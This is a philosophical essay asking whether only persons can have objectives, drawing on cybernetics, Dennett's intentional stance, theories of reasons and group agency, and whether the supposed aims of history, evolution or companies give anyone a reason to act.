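# Whether Only Persons Can Have Objectives, and Whether the Objectives of History or Evolution Give Anyone a Reason to Act

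## The question, and the terms it needs

An objective is a state of affairs that something is trying to bring about. People ascribe objectives to each other, and also to companies, machines, species and history. An aunt may tell a couple without children that evolution wants us to reproduce. A revolutionary may tell a doubting comrade, "History demands it." A manager may tell staff to work late because the company wants growth. Each speaker ascribes an objective to something other than a human being and expects the listener to act on it.

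To find out whether the sentence about the company is true, we can at least look at the board's minutes, the budget and the bonuses. The sentence about evolution is harder to check. People alive today descend from ancestors who reproduced, but that is a fact about ancestry, and it isn't obvious what it has to do with wanting. For history, it is harder still to say what would count as evidence. Even if all three sentences are true, the couple could accept all of evolutionary biology and still ask whether it gives them a reason to act.

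The bearer question is whether a given thing has objectives at all. The reasons question is whether its objective, if it has one, gives anyone a reason to act. Both depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### Objectives, tendencies and functions

A tendency is a direction in which a process regularly moves, whether or not anything is trying to move it there. Rivers tend to reach the sea, though no river is trying to, because water runs downhill and downhill usually leads to the sea. Where it leads somewhere else, the water goes there instead, as the Jordan flows into the Dead Sea. A result is just the state in which a process happens to end, and it need not recur. A landslide may block a road once and never again.

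The difference between a tendency and an objective is clearest when something gets in the way. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1918) compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, even though a short detour would bring them to the metal. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet if nothing stops him, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it. He can take any number of paths to the same end, while the filings can't change their path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accident. James calls the kind of end the filings reach a "mere passive result".

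Pumping blood is a heart's function, which falls between a mere result and an objective. A function is what a part or trait is for, and on the leading account that is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, the philosopher Mark Okrent contrasts a heart with the lion it belongs to. A healthy heart always pumps, but a healthy lion sometimes hunts buffalo and sometimes sleeps in full view of them, so something in the lion must differ between the two occasions, and we call it a desire. Okrent follows Aristotle in accepting that the heart has an end of its own. That end is a function as defined above, not an objective, because nothing in the heart represents a body well supplied with blood.

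Stout's doctoral thesis, *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), makes nearly the same distinction but argues for it differently. When someone waters a plant so that it will not die in the drought, the fact that explains the watering also justifies it. Stout argues that only purposeful activity has this kind of explanation, so he gives a separate account of evolutionary function.

### Agents and persons

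An agent is a system that represents its surroundings and acts on them to bring about its objectives. Responding to the surroundings is not enough to make something an agent, since, as Okrent observes, an iron bar responds to water vapour by rusting, and does so more dependably than any lion responds to a buffalo. A lion's actions depend on whether she is hungry and where she judges the buffalo to be. If she sees that it is upwind, she crouches in the grass, but if she has misjudged its position, she acts on the misjudgement. No law linking buffalo positions to lion movements will therefore predict what she does.

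A person is an agent that can reflect on its objectives, answer for them and make commitments that others can hold it to. The lion is not a person, since nobody can ask her to justify the hunt. The definition does not require a person to be human, and it does not yet count a newborn as a person, though this implies nothing about how anyone should treat newborns.

The distinction between agents and persons corresponds to an old dispute that Okrent traces to Aristotle and Kant. Kant held that only a rational being can act on its own representation of a law, and that having a will means having this capacity. Some of Kant's heirs conclude that when we say the lion crouches because the buffalo is upwind, the reason is ours, and we attribute it to her to make sense of what she does. Okrent thinks this gets the order wrong. He argues that nothing could act on a principle unless it could already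 act in order to get something, and that many creatures act to get things without acting on principles. On his view, the lion can act on a reason without noticing that she has it.

Okrent is persuasive about the lion. But the Kantian has a point too, because persons, unlike lions, can offer their objectives to others as reasons to act. The aunt, the revolutionary and the manager all do this on behalf of a third party.

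### Reasons to act

A reason to act is a consideration that counts in favour of someone's doing something. Philosophers call this a normative reason, and keep it apart from whatever moved a person or explains what they did. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, imagines someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. His motivating reason, the thing he took to favour jumping, was that the hotel was on fire. An explanatory reason is anything that accounts for the jump, such as his false belief or a faulty alarm that caused it. He had no normative reason to jump at all, and if the canal was frozen he had a normative reason not to, although he did not know it. (Parfit himself uses "motivating" and "explanatory" for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reserves "motivating" for what the agent takes to favour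 the action, which is the more useful habit here.)

Explanatory and normative reasons are easy to confuse in discussions of evolution. Natural selection may well explain why so many people want children. The couple can accept this explanatory reason without taking it to favour having a child. The aunt needs a normative reason, one that does favour having a child.

She also needs to say whose reason it is, and for what. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats "is a reason for" as a relation with four places. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons* writes it as R(*p*, *x*, *c*, *a*), meaning that the fact *p* is a reason for the person *x*, in circumstances *c*, to do *a*. "Evolution wants us to reproduce" supplies a candidate for *p* and hints at the rest. "History demands it" does much less. The speaker names no fact and doesn't tell the comrade why the demand falls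 on him rather than on somebody else.

Philosophers disagree about where normative reasons come from. Bernard Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. Those motivations include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires, and they need not be selfish. Not every wish gives a person a reason. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin.

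Parfit and Scanlon deny that reasons depend on motivation in this way. Parfit holds that facts about what is worth achieving give us our reasons, even if we lack the corresponding desire. Scanlon, in his *Précis of what we owe to each other* (2003), takes the idea of a reason as basic and argues that we almost never have a reason to act because doing so would satisfy a desire. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, uses the term "hybrid view" for a middle position on which desires and values both supply reasons.

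Williams's main example concerns whether a family's past can give someone a reason to act. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family's past gives him no reason to enlist, and argues roughly as follows. Any reason must be capable of explaining what somebody does. The mere truth that there is a reason for Owen to enlist could not explain his enlisting, because it was supposed to be true even while nothing moved him to do it. His coming to believe it might explain his enlisting, but then he would have acquired a new motivation, and the family would have to maintain that he acquired it by deliberating correctly. He could deliberate only from motivations he already had, and if he reached the new one that way, he had a reason in Williams's own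 sense all along. Williams finds it very plausible that all claims about reasons of the family's sort are false.

On Parfit's theory, whether Owen has a reason to enlist depends on whether anything about soldiering or family honour makes enlisting worth while, not on what he feels. Parfit adds that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having one aim rather than another, and that a theory that begins from our aims cannot account for them.

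Each side makes an awkward concession. Williams accepts that a man who needs medicine has no reason, in the internal sense, to take it if after full and accurate reflection he really has no interest in his health, though Williams thinks we seldom know that this is so. Parfit concedes that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for", so anyone who doubts that Owen has such a reason has no further definition to test the claim against.

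On both Williams's view and Parfit's, the fact that something has an objective is not enough by itself to give everyone else a reason to further it, so their disagreement matters less to the comrade than one might expect. On Williams's view, "history demands it" can give him a reason only if something he already cares about supports doing what history demands. On Parfit's, what history supposedly demands must be worth achieving, and then it is hard to see what the demand adds.

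### The argument, and four ways to resist it

Someone who distrusts all talk of what history and evolution want might put the case like this:

1. Only persons have objectives.
2. History and evolution are not persons.
3. So history and evolution have no objectives.
4. Only an objective that someone has could give a reason in the way that "history demands it" is meant to.
5. So the objectives of history and evolution give nobody a reason to act.

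The argument is valid, or nearly so, and it fits a common modern picture of nature. *God and evolution 3*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, describes a world in which laws come first, then organisms evolve with parts that behave as if for a purpose, and creatures with plans and intentions appear only after that. In this picture, purpose exists in a small part of the world and does not drive the whole.

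The words "in the way" in step 4 matter because many facts about evolution give people reasons to act, whether or not evolution has objectives. For example, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, which is a good reason for doctors to prescribe antibiotics sparingly. That reason comes from this tendency and the harm it does to patients.

There are four ways to resist the argument. One is to deny step 1 by saying that agents which are not persons also have objectives. The example of the lion makes this hard to dismiss. Other examples may include some AI systems and group agents, which are bodies of people organised so that they form and pursue objectives as one. This response is promising for the manager but does little for the revolutionary or the aunt. If "agent" replaces "person" in steps 1 and 2, the same argument still applies to their cases, unless someone can show that history or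 evolution represents its surroundings and acts on them.

A bolder reply, the super-person move, is that the objective belongs to a larger person. It either denies step 2 or replaces history with someone who stands behind it. James saw that it leads to religion, since those who cannot shake off the impression that the cosmos exists for the sake of something "place intelligence at the heart of it and have a religion". A believer in providence can make the move openly and consistently, by holding that history has an objective because God has one for it. A secular revolutionary who talks of history's demands may be making the same move without noticing.

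Perhaps an objective need not belong to anyone or anything. Aristotle held that a fetus develops as it does in order to become a free-standing organism of a certain kind, though, as Okrent notes, he knew that no one designs its development. If nature contains ends that belong to no mind, then steps 1 to 3 could all be true and history might still have an end, so step 4 would have to be rejected. Defining an objective as something that someone or something is trying to bring about excludes such ends, so a defender of this reply would have reason to dispute the definition. But the defender would still have to explain how an end that nobody has could give anyone a reason to act, and Aristotle's example does not help to explain this.

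The remaining reply is that talk of such objectives is shorthand for what real people want. Someone who gives this reply can accept every step of the argument about the literal sentence and say that the speaker never meant it literally. "The company wants growth" would then mean that the owners and directors want it, and that they have some authority over the staff. Philosophers call this a reduction, meaning that claims about a thing's objective can be restated entirely as claims about what real agents want and do. For a company this is at least plausible. The comrade may reasonably ask whose wants "history" stands for, and they could turn out to be the central committee's. "Evolution" doesn't stand for anyone's wants. A biologist who says that evolution "wants" something is abbreviating a fact about which variants left more descendants, and the aunt may be the only person in the example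 who wants the couple to have children.

None of these replies settles the reasons question by itself, because someone can have an objective without giving others a reason to serve it. A burglar is a person with the objective of stealing a householder's silver, but that gives her no reason to help him. It does give her a reason to lock the window, but that is a reason to guard against his objective, and the aunt and the revolutionary are asking people to further one. People can also have reasons to act when no objective is involved. A river in flood is not trying to do anything, but the people who live beside it still have an excellent reason to carry their furniture upstairs.

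## What something must be like to have an objective

Whether only persons have objectives depends on what it takes to have one, and philosophers and scientists disagree about that. On the most lenient account, a torpedo has an objective, while on the most demanding, neither a cat stalking a mouse nor a one-year-old crawling towards a toy has one in the full sense. The cat and the child are good test cases because almost anyone watching them would say that each is trying to get something, yet neither can reflect on its objectives or answer for them, so neither is a person.

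### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

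Many scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, removed that difficulty with the engineering idea of negative feedback. The gap between a thing's present state and some final state controls what it does next, so that the gap shrinks. A target-seeking torpedo turns left if the target lies to its left, and turns back if it has gone too far. Signals from the target's present position guide the torpedo, so no future event has to cause its turns.

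"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock's makers had a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random.

They also did not think that feedback guarantees success. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction in the other direction, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, make similar swings when they try to drink from a glass of water, and spill it.

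The cat passes this test easily. It even runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba apparently can only follow whatever attracts it.

A snake striking at a frog fits the theory of feedback less well. The strike is so fast that no signal from the frog could alter it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count it as purposeful, since they require only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, and the snake saw the frog before it struck. But then something in the snake must have kept the strike aimed at the frog after signals could no longer alter it, and the theory does not describe what that was.

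### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later developed the idea into a general theory of goal-directed systems. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines the theory's two central notions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon hunting over a field is both plastic and persistent, and so is James's Romeo when he finds a wall in his way.

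On this theory, the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water is also goal-directed. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it. The theory applies to kidneys, falcons and heat-seeking missiles without referring to minds. Nor does it matter where a system came from. A missile that came together by accident would still be goal-directed, and one that its designers meant to kill enemy soldiers might in fact be organised to kill bystanders.

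The theory also covers a marble in a bowl. The marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, so it is plastic. It rolls back if pushed away from the bottom, so it is persistent. But nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. It has become the standard counterexample because so many things behave like it, including pendulums and almost anything else that settles into an equilibrium. Nagel himself admitted that if all of these counted as goal-directed, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

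A little mechanics shows how deep the problem goes. For a small marble near the bottom of a round bowl, the force pushing it back is roughly

*F* = −(*mg*/*R*)*x*,

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *R* the radius of the bowl's curve and *x* the distance from the bottom. Now take a room that is too cold, and a heater whose output is proportional to the shortfall from the temperature on the dial. Its output is

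*H* = −*K*(*T* − *T*₀),

where *T* is the room's temperature, *T*₀ the one on the dial and *K* a constant. Both equations describe a correction proportional to an error, so the form of the correction cannot tell us which of the two systems, if either, has an objective.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues could reply that they reserve purpose for active behaviour, and that the marble's behaviour is passive because it supplies none of the energy for its movement. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy stays in the air. A hawk soaring in search of a rabbit surely has an objective, so the source of the energy is the wrong test for whether something has one.

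Nagel tried to exclude the marble in the bowl by adding a condition about independence. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. The balance between disturbance and correction therefore comes from the way the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that the same is true of the marble, because it no longer rolls back if someone smashes the bowl.

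Bedau deals with other repairs in the same way, by describing pendulums that meet the proposed conditions but aren't trying to do anything. If a goal-directed system needs two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. If the causal connections must be complex and indirect, Bedau hangs the bob on a rubber band, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge.

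Bedau proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is not good for anything. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble moves as before, but its movement now benefits the creature and forms part of a goal-directed system. In his sense, something can benefit only if it has interests of its own, as even a plant does. The whirlpool in a draining bath has none, although it needs a steady flow of water to keep going.

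This explains why a balance organ has a function, but it explains objectives less well. Two families may pursue a feud with great ingenuity for decades, each with the objective of ruining the other, even though the feud does nobody any good, including themselves.

Another difficulty for the theory is identifying a goal that is never reached. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges. What makes its goal a mouse rather than a bird? The fact that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out doesn't settle this, because it would also go after a bowl of cream, and it was not crouching there for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the owner brings salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat abandons the mouse it had been waiting for. It doesn't help to say that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it, because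 the same is true of anything.

Tugby concludes that we should take seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property, irreducible to patterns of behaviour. One could instead conclude that the theorists were right to look at patterns of behaviour but wrong to judge them one episode at a time, or that they should have examined what was happening inside the cat.

### The intentional stance

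Daniel Dennett takes the whole pattern of a thing's behaviour and asks how we can best predict it. Sometimes we can work from its physical make-up. For an alarm clock, it is easier to assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do. For a person or a cat, we usually take what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way really does have beliefs and desires.

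This helps us decide what a cat at a mousehole wants. If the cat chased a mouse into the hole a minute ago and ignored the birds outside on its way back to it, we make better sense of its behavior by crediting it with a desire for the mouse than with a desire for a bird.

It also helps the child's parents predict that she will crawl round the sofa if the toy is behind it, pull at a blanket that covers the toy and protest if someone takes the toy away. They can predict this without knowing which hand or knee she will move first.

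Dennett himself raises the obvious worry that the method is too easy to apply, using the lectern in front of him as an example. Perhaps the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will keep still.

Economists and computer scientists have a more general version. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Take anything at all, and let *h** be the complete history of what it did. Now define

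*u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h**, and *u*(*h*) = 0 for every other history.

For any thing, we can define a function *u* that is highest when the thing does whatever it actually does. If maximising such a function were enough to have an objective, a landslide would have one and would always achieve it. Everything maximises some function in this sense, so we learn nothing about a cat by learning that it does.

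Dennett replies that we gain no predictive power by attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same goes for *u*, because nobody can write it down without first knowing *h**, and once we know *h** there is nothing left to predict.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way to make this precise. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots, each of which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. But suppose a picture consists of ten rows, each with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, apart from a few stray dots. A sender can describe the rule and list the exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

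Dennett points out in a footnote that we can't save bits by giving a picture a short name, such as "F", and sending only the name. A general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the longest names would take as many bits as the pictures. The function *u* is such a name. To specify it, we have to specify the entire history *h**, so *u* doesn't compress it.

An objector could instead choose the function in advance, for example by assigning 1 to every history that obeys the laws of physics and 0 to the rest. This would predict new cases, but only because the function includes the laws of physics. The marble is a slightly harder case, because "It wants to be as low as possible" lets us predict where it will stop in bowls we haven't tried. But if there is a dent halfway down, the marble may settle there. "It rolls downhill until it can't" is just as short and also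 gets the dent right, so we don't need to mention what the marble wants. For the child, no comparably short description that leaves out what she wants would predict her route round the sofa. Some researchers have tried to turn this comparison into a numerical measure of how goal-directed an AI system is.

Dennett doesn't try to separate things that really have beliefs from things that we merely treat as if they did. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. Dennett thinks that even lightning can be treated this way with a little success.

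This may make objectives look like a product of our own ignorance. Robert Nozick raised this worry with Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, and asking whether we would have no beliefs or desires from their point of view.

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares. But they would not understand what had happened unless they saw that countless other movements, made by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that two people will arrive by car within the hour with a bottle. A Martian would have to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes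 to reach the same prediction.

That is a good answer to the charge that everything depends on the observer, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know what is going on inside. Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, make long detours around obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites experiments showing that they don't plan these routes, though they seem to survey the ground first. They follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which usually leads them to the prey. An observer who credited the spider with a plan would make many correct predictions but misunderstand how it hunts.

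Dennett could reply that the observer's predictions would start to fail if an experimenter changed the lines. That seems right, but it brings his view closer to its rivals. If the predictions must hold in enough new situations, only something with the right sort of inner organisation will meet that requirement.

### Inner representation

Other philosophers start from a system's inner organisation. For Jerry Fodor, having a desire means having a structure in the brain that works like a sentence in an inner language. Fred Dretske requires less. He holds that an inner state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and that it explains behaviour if it came to control movement because of what it indicates. Philip Pettit describes an agent by what its states do, whatever they are made of. Some states represent how things are, others set goals, and the agent acts to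 make the world match those goals.

Okasha reaches a similar view after reviewing the failures of the behavioural theories. He thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything important in common, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process. This state need not be conscious.

On this account, the cat is waiting for a mouse because it represents one, even if the mousehole is empty. A salmon can likewise be heading for the stream where it hatched although the stream has dried up. The snake's strike stays aimed at the frog because the snake settled on the frog before striking. The account also fits people who change their minds or give up better than a theory built on persistence does.

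Something that has an objective can make mistakes in pursuing it. A well-known example comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, and Barandiaran and Rama use it as a case study in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. An infant finds a toy several times in one place, A, then watches an adult hide it in another place, B, but still reaches for A. Calling this an error assumes that she was reaching for the toy. A marble that settles in a dent on its way down has not made an error, because it was not trying to reach the bottom.

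It is hard to say whether a thermostat wants the room to be warm. According to Okasha, one way to pursue a goal is to represent it, compare it with the actual state and change the actual state accordingly. An ordinary thermostat does this almost literally, since it has a setting on a dial and a part that responds to the temperature.

Dennett observes that a thermostat's mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it concerns warmth. He then imagines giving it an eye to see people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it that the room is cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. As we add more, its states play more roles, and it becomes harder to find anything else that they could be about. At some point we should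 say that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room.

If Dennett is right, representation comes in degrees. A homing missile uses information about where its target is, and some missiles predict where it will be, but they can use this information only to hit the target. A cat that sees a mouse can chase it, wait for it or, if it isn't hungry, ignore it. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent distinguishes plants and wasps, which act for ends without having beliefs or desires, from animals that respond flexibly to new conditions and can recognize and correct their mistakes.

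Experiments can help show whether particular animals have objectives. Okasha describes two tests proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then conditions it so that the food loses its value. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing for the sake of the food, but if it goes on, it is acting from habit. The second test is whether the rat can learn that a different action now produces the reward. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, since an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes the reward.

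An inner goal can also differ from the function of the behaviour it guides. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day as the light changes. The philosopher Larry Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, and that its function is to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha suspects that the movement actually benefits them by helping them avoid predators. Either way, natural selection favoured the movement for an effect other than the goal that guides it. Biologists therefore have reason to be cautious about describing an animal as trying to maximise its fitness.

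Not everyone accepts that animals have the required states. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires, which would exclude both the cat and the one-year-old. The ethologist David McFarland went further and denied that even human behaviour is truly goal-directed. Okasha replies that if inner representations cause much of what humans do, then evolutionary continuity and similarities between nervous systems give us every reason to think the same may be true of some other animals. Okasha's position seems stronger, partly because Davidson's implies, implausibly, that a child would begin to want her toy only when she had learned to talk.

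Tugby instead objects that thermostats and other simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have inner representations in any literal sense. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single theory to cover thermostats and people. It is less of a problem if an objective is something that a thing is trying to bring about, because then a theory of objectives needn't cover thermostats.

### Reflective endorsement

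A defender of the premise that only persons have objectives needs a condition that excludes the cat and the child as well. The best candidate is the ability to reflect on what one wants. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons care which of their desires move them to act. He called creatures that have desires but don't care which ones move them "wantons", and counted animals and very young children among them. Christine Korsgaard argues that because we are self-conscious, we can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives us a reason to act, which the cat can't do.

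Frankfurt and Korsgaard describe something important about persons, but neither offers much support for the premise that only persons can have objectives. Frankfurt's wantons have desires and can work out how to satisfy them, and Korsgaard accepts that other animals act. On both accounts, these creatures lack a certain relation to their own objectives.

Frankfurt's example of an unwilling drug addict makes it even harder to treat endorsement as a condition for having an objective. The addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire would not move him. Suppose he lies to borrow money, crosses the city and waits two hours for his dealer. He is plainly trying to get the drug, even though he would reject that goal if he could, and denying that it is his objective would leave these actions unexplained.

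The defender could require only the capacity to reflect, which the addict has. This would also avoid the odd result that a man who absent-mindedly reaches for his coffee has no objective. But it implies that if two creatures hunted the same prey in the same way, guided by the same kind of inner states, only the one with an unused capacity for reflection would be trying to catch anything, which is hard to believe.

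A better reply is that the cat and the child have objectives, but only in a weaker sense. This reply has some merit, since only a person can justify an objective, promise to give it up or ask others to support it.

However, the reply gives up the original premise, because it grants that the cat has an objective. It may still be true that only persons have objectives in the full sense, but that does not show that history and evolution have none in the thinner sense. Showing that requires a separate argument that they fail the more modest conditions too. The extra conditions for the full sense mostly concern justifying and sharing objectives, so they bear more on whether an objective gives anyone a reason to act than on who or what can have one.

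In the table, "feedback" means the condition that Rosenblueth and his colleagues proposed, including their requirement that the behaviour be active. "Barely" marks candidates that pass only on a generous reading.

| Candidate | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Intentional stance | Inner representation | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes | No | No | No |
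| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely | Barely | No |
| Homing missile | Yes | Yes | Barely | Barely | No |
| Hunting cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-year-old child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

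## Institutions: objectives of their own, or the wants of their members

A company seems to pass most of the tests that a hunting cat passes. Its accounts and forecasts represent how things stand, it has targets, and when sales fall short of a target it changes its prices or products. It can also make mistakes, such as building a factory for customers who don't exist. So a manager who says the company wants growth may be saying something literally true. But people do all of this, including keeping the accounts and setting the targets, and perhaps the company wants nothing beyond what those people want.

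### How a company decides

The philosopher Peter French gave an influential answer to this doubt in 1979. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, with a chart of offices that settles who may decide what and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own, which usually refer to its established policies. French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil who read reports from their subordinates and vote on whether the company will join a uranium cartel. If they follow the procedure and their decision carries out company policy, then on French's view Gulf Oil joins the cartel for reasons of its own, even if the executives voted for private reasons.

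This explains why three directors commit the company when they vote in the boardroom but not when they agree over lunch. But the structure that matters is the one people follow, which can differ from the official chart. If the written policy puts safety above speed, but managers ignore it and pay bonuses for speed, the company is pursuing speed.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that a group agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. A sunflower that turns with the sun isn't flexible enough to be an agent. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright is, because it registers the size and position of each bottle and adjusts its movements accordingly.

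Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together for a shared end, but nothing about the group's organisation determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what such helpful individuals would have thought of. A company, a church or a club has procedures for making new plans. These usually determine what it would do in different circumstances, and the answer can stay the same when the staff change.

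List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) uses a more lenient test, under which anything that represents its surroundings and acts on goals is an intentional agent. He accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat as passing, so passing does little to set a company apart. Pettit's question about the life raft is more useful because it separates companies from crowds.

### Three judges

None of this shows that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought they could not. In a passage that List quotes, Quinton calls talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical". For him, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are.

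This may be true of the working class, but it is false of a court. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway. The judges vote as follows.

| | Did he have the duty? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
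| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three judges can each be consistent even though a court that followed the majority of them on every question would contradict itself. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered this problem, and Christian List and Philip Pettit made it central to their book *Group Agency* (2011).

A little arithmetic shows why it happens. Suppose that liability depends on *k* conditions, and that a fraction *a* of the judges accepts each one. Then a fraction 1 − *a* rejects any given condition, so at most *k*(1 − *a*) of them reject at least one, and the fraction who accept every condition is at least

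1 − *k*(1 − *a*).

If two thirds of the judges accept each of two conditions, at least one judge in three must accept both. With three conditions, there may be no judge who accepts them all. List describes a court in which the judges must also decide whether the contract was valid, and each judge rejects a different condition. Every condition wins by two votes to one, yet no judge thinks the defendant liable. A majority for liability is certain only if more than three quarters of the judges accept each of two conditions, or more than five sixths accept each of three.

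The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the conditions and deriving its verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, even though two judges in the first court and all three in List's disagree. Or it can vote only on liability, find for the defendant, and take no collective view about the conditions.

List and Pettit proved that, for suitably connected questions, no voting system can meet four requirements at once. Pauer-Studer sets these out in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*. The system must accept any combination of consistent and complete individual views, always produce consistent and complete views for the group, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, by looking only at what members think about that question. List and Pettit give up the last requirement, so that a group can settle some questions based on its answers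 to others.

In practice, groups often meet the problem over months or years, because they decide one thing at a time. Pettit describes a procedure in which members vote on each question as it arises, check the result against their earlier votes, and must revise something if there is a conflict. Suppose our court affirms the duty in March and the act in April, and then votes against liability in May. Whichever of these decisions the judges reverse, the court will end up with at least one view that most of them reject.

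The same thing can happen with objectives. For example, a theatre might have three directors, two of whom want to stage an opera next season. Two, but not the same two, think an opera would require higher ticket prices. Only the one director in both majorities wants to raise prices. If the board stands by both majority votes, the theatre will set out to raise its prices although most of its directors oppose the increase.

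We therefore can't find out what an institution is trying to do by polling its members on what they want. It is less clear that the institution has an objective of its own. A court can reach a verdict without wanting anything, because a verdict is a judgement. Even in the theatre, a clerk who knew the directors' votes and the rule for combining them could work out that prices must rise. But the theatre is trying to raise them only if somebody acts on that result, by printing the new price list and thinking again if the seats don't sell.

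### Dependence and translation

The clerk's calculation suggests a better reduction than Quinton's. In *From plural to institutional agency*, Ludwig argues that we can understand the actions of corporations and nation states entirely in terms of the agency of individuals, using concepts built from those we already apply to individual action. This is a strong form of methodological individualism, the view that explanations in social science should rest on what individuals think and do.

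*Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) applies this approach to talk of what corporations believe and want, using the notion of a status role. A coin is money because people accept it as money, and it needn't do anything. A treasurer also holds her position because people accept that she holds it, but her position is a status role because she fulfils its function partly through her own deliberate acts.

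"The theatre wants to raise its prices" might then mean roughly that the people everyone accepts as directors have voted for the opera and for the condition about prices, and that they and the staff accept a rule committing the directors to whatever follows from their votes, which the staff intend to carry out. This restatement refers to several people, their roles and a rule, without attributing any want to the theatre.

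The example of the three judges refutes Quinton's reduction but not Ludwig's. It shows that a group's view on a question may differ from the majority's view on that question. Ludwig can accept this because his restatement includes the votes on the other questions and the rule.

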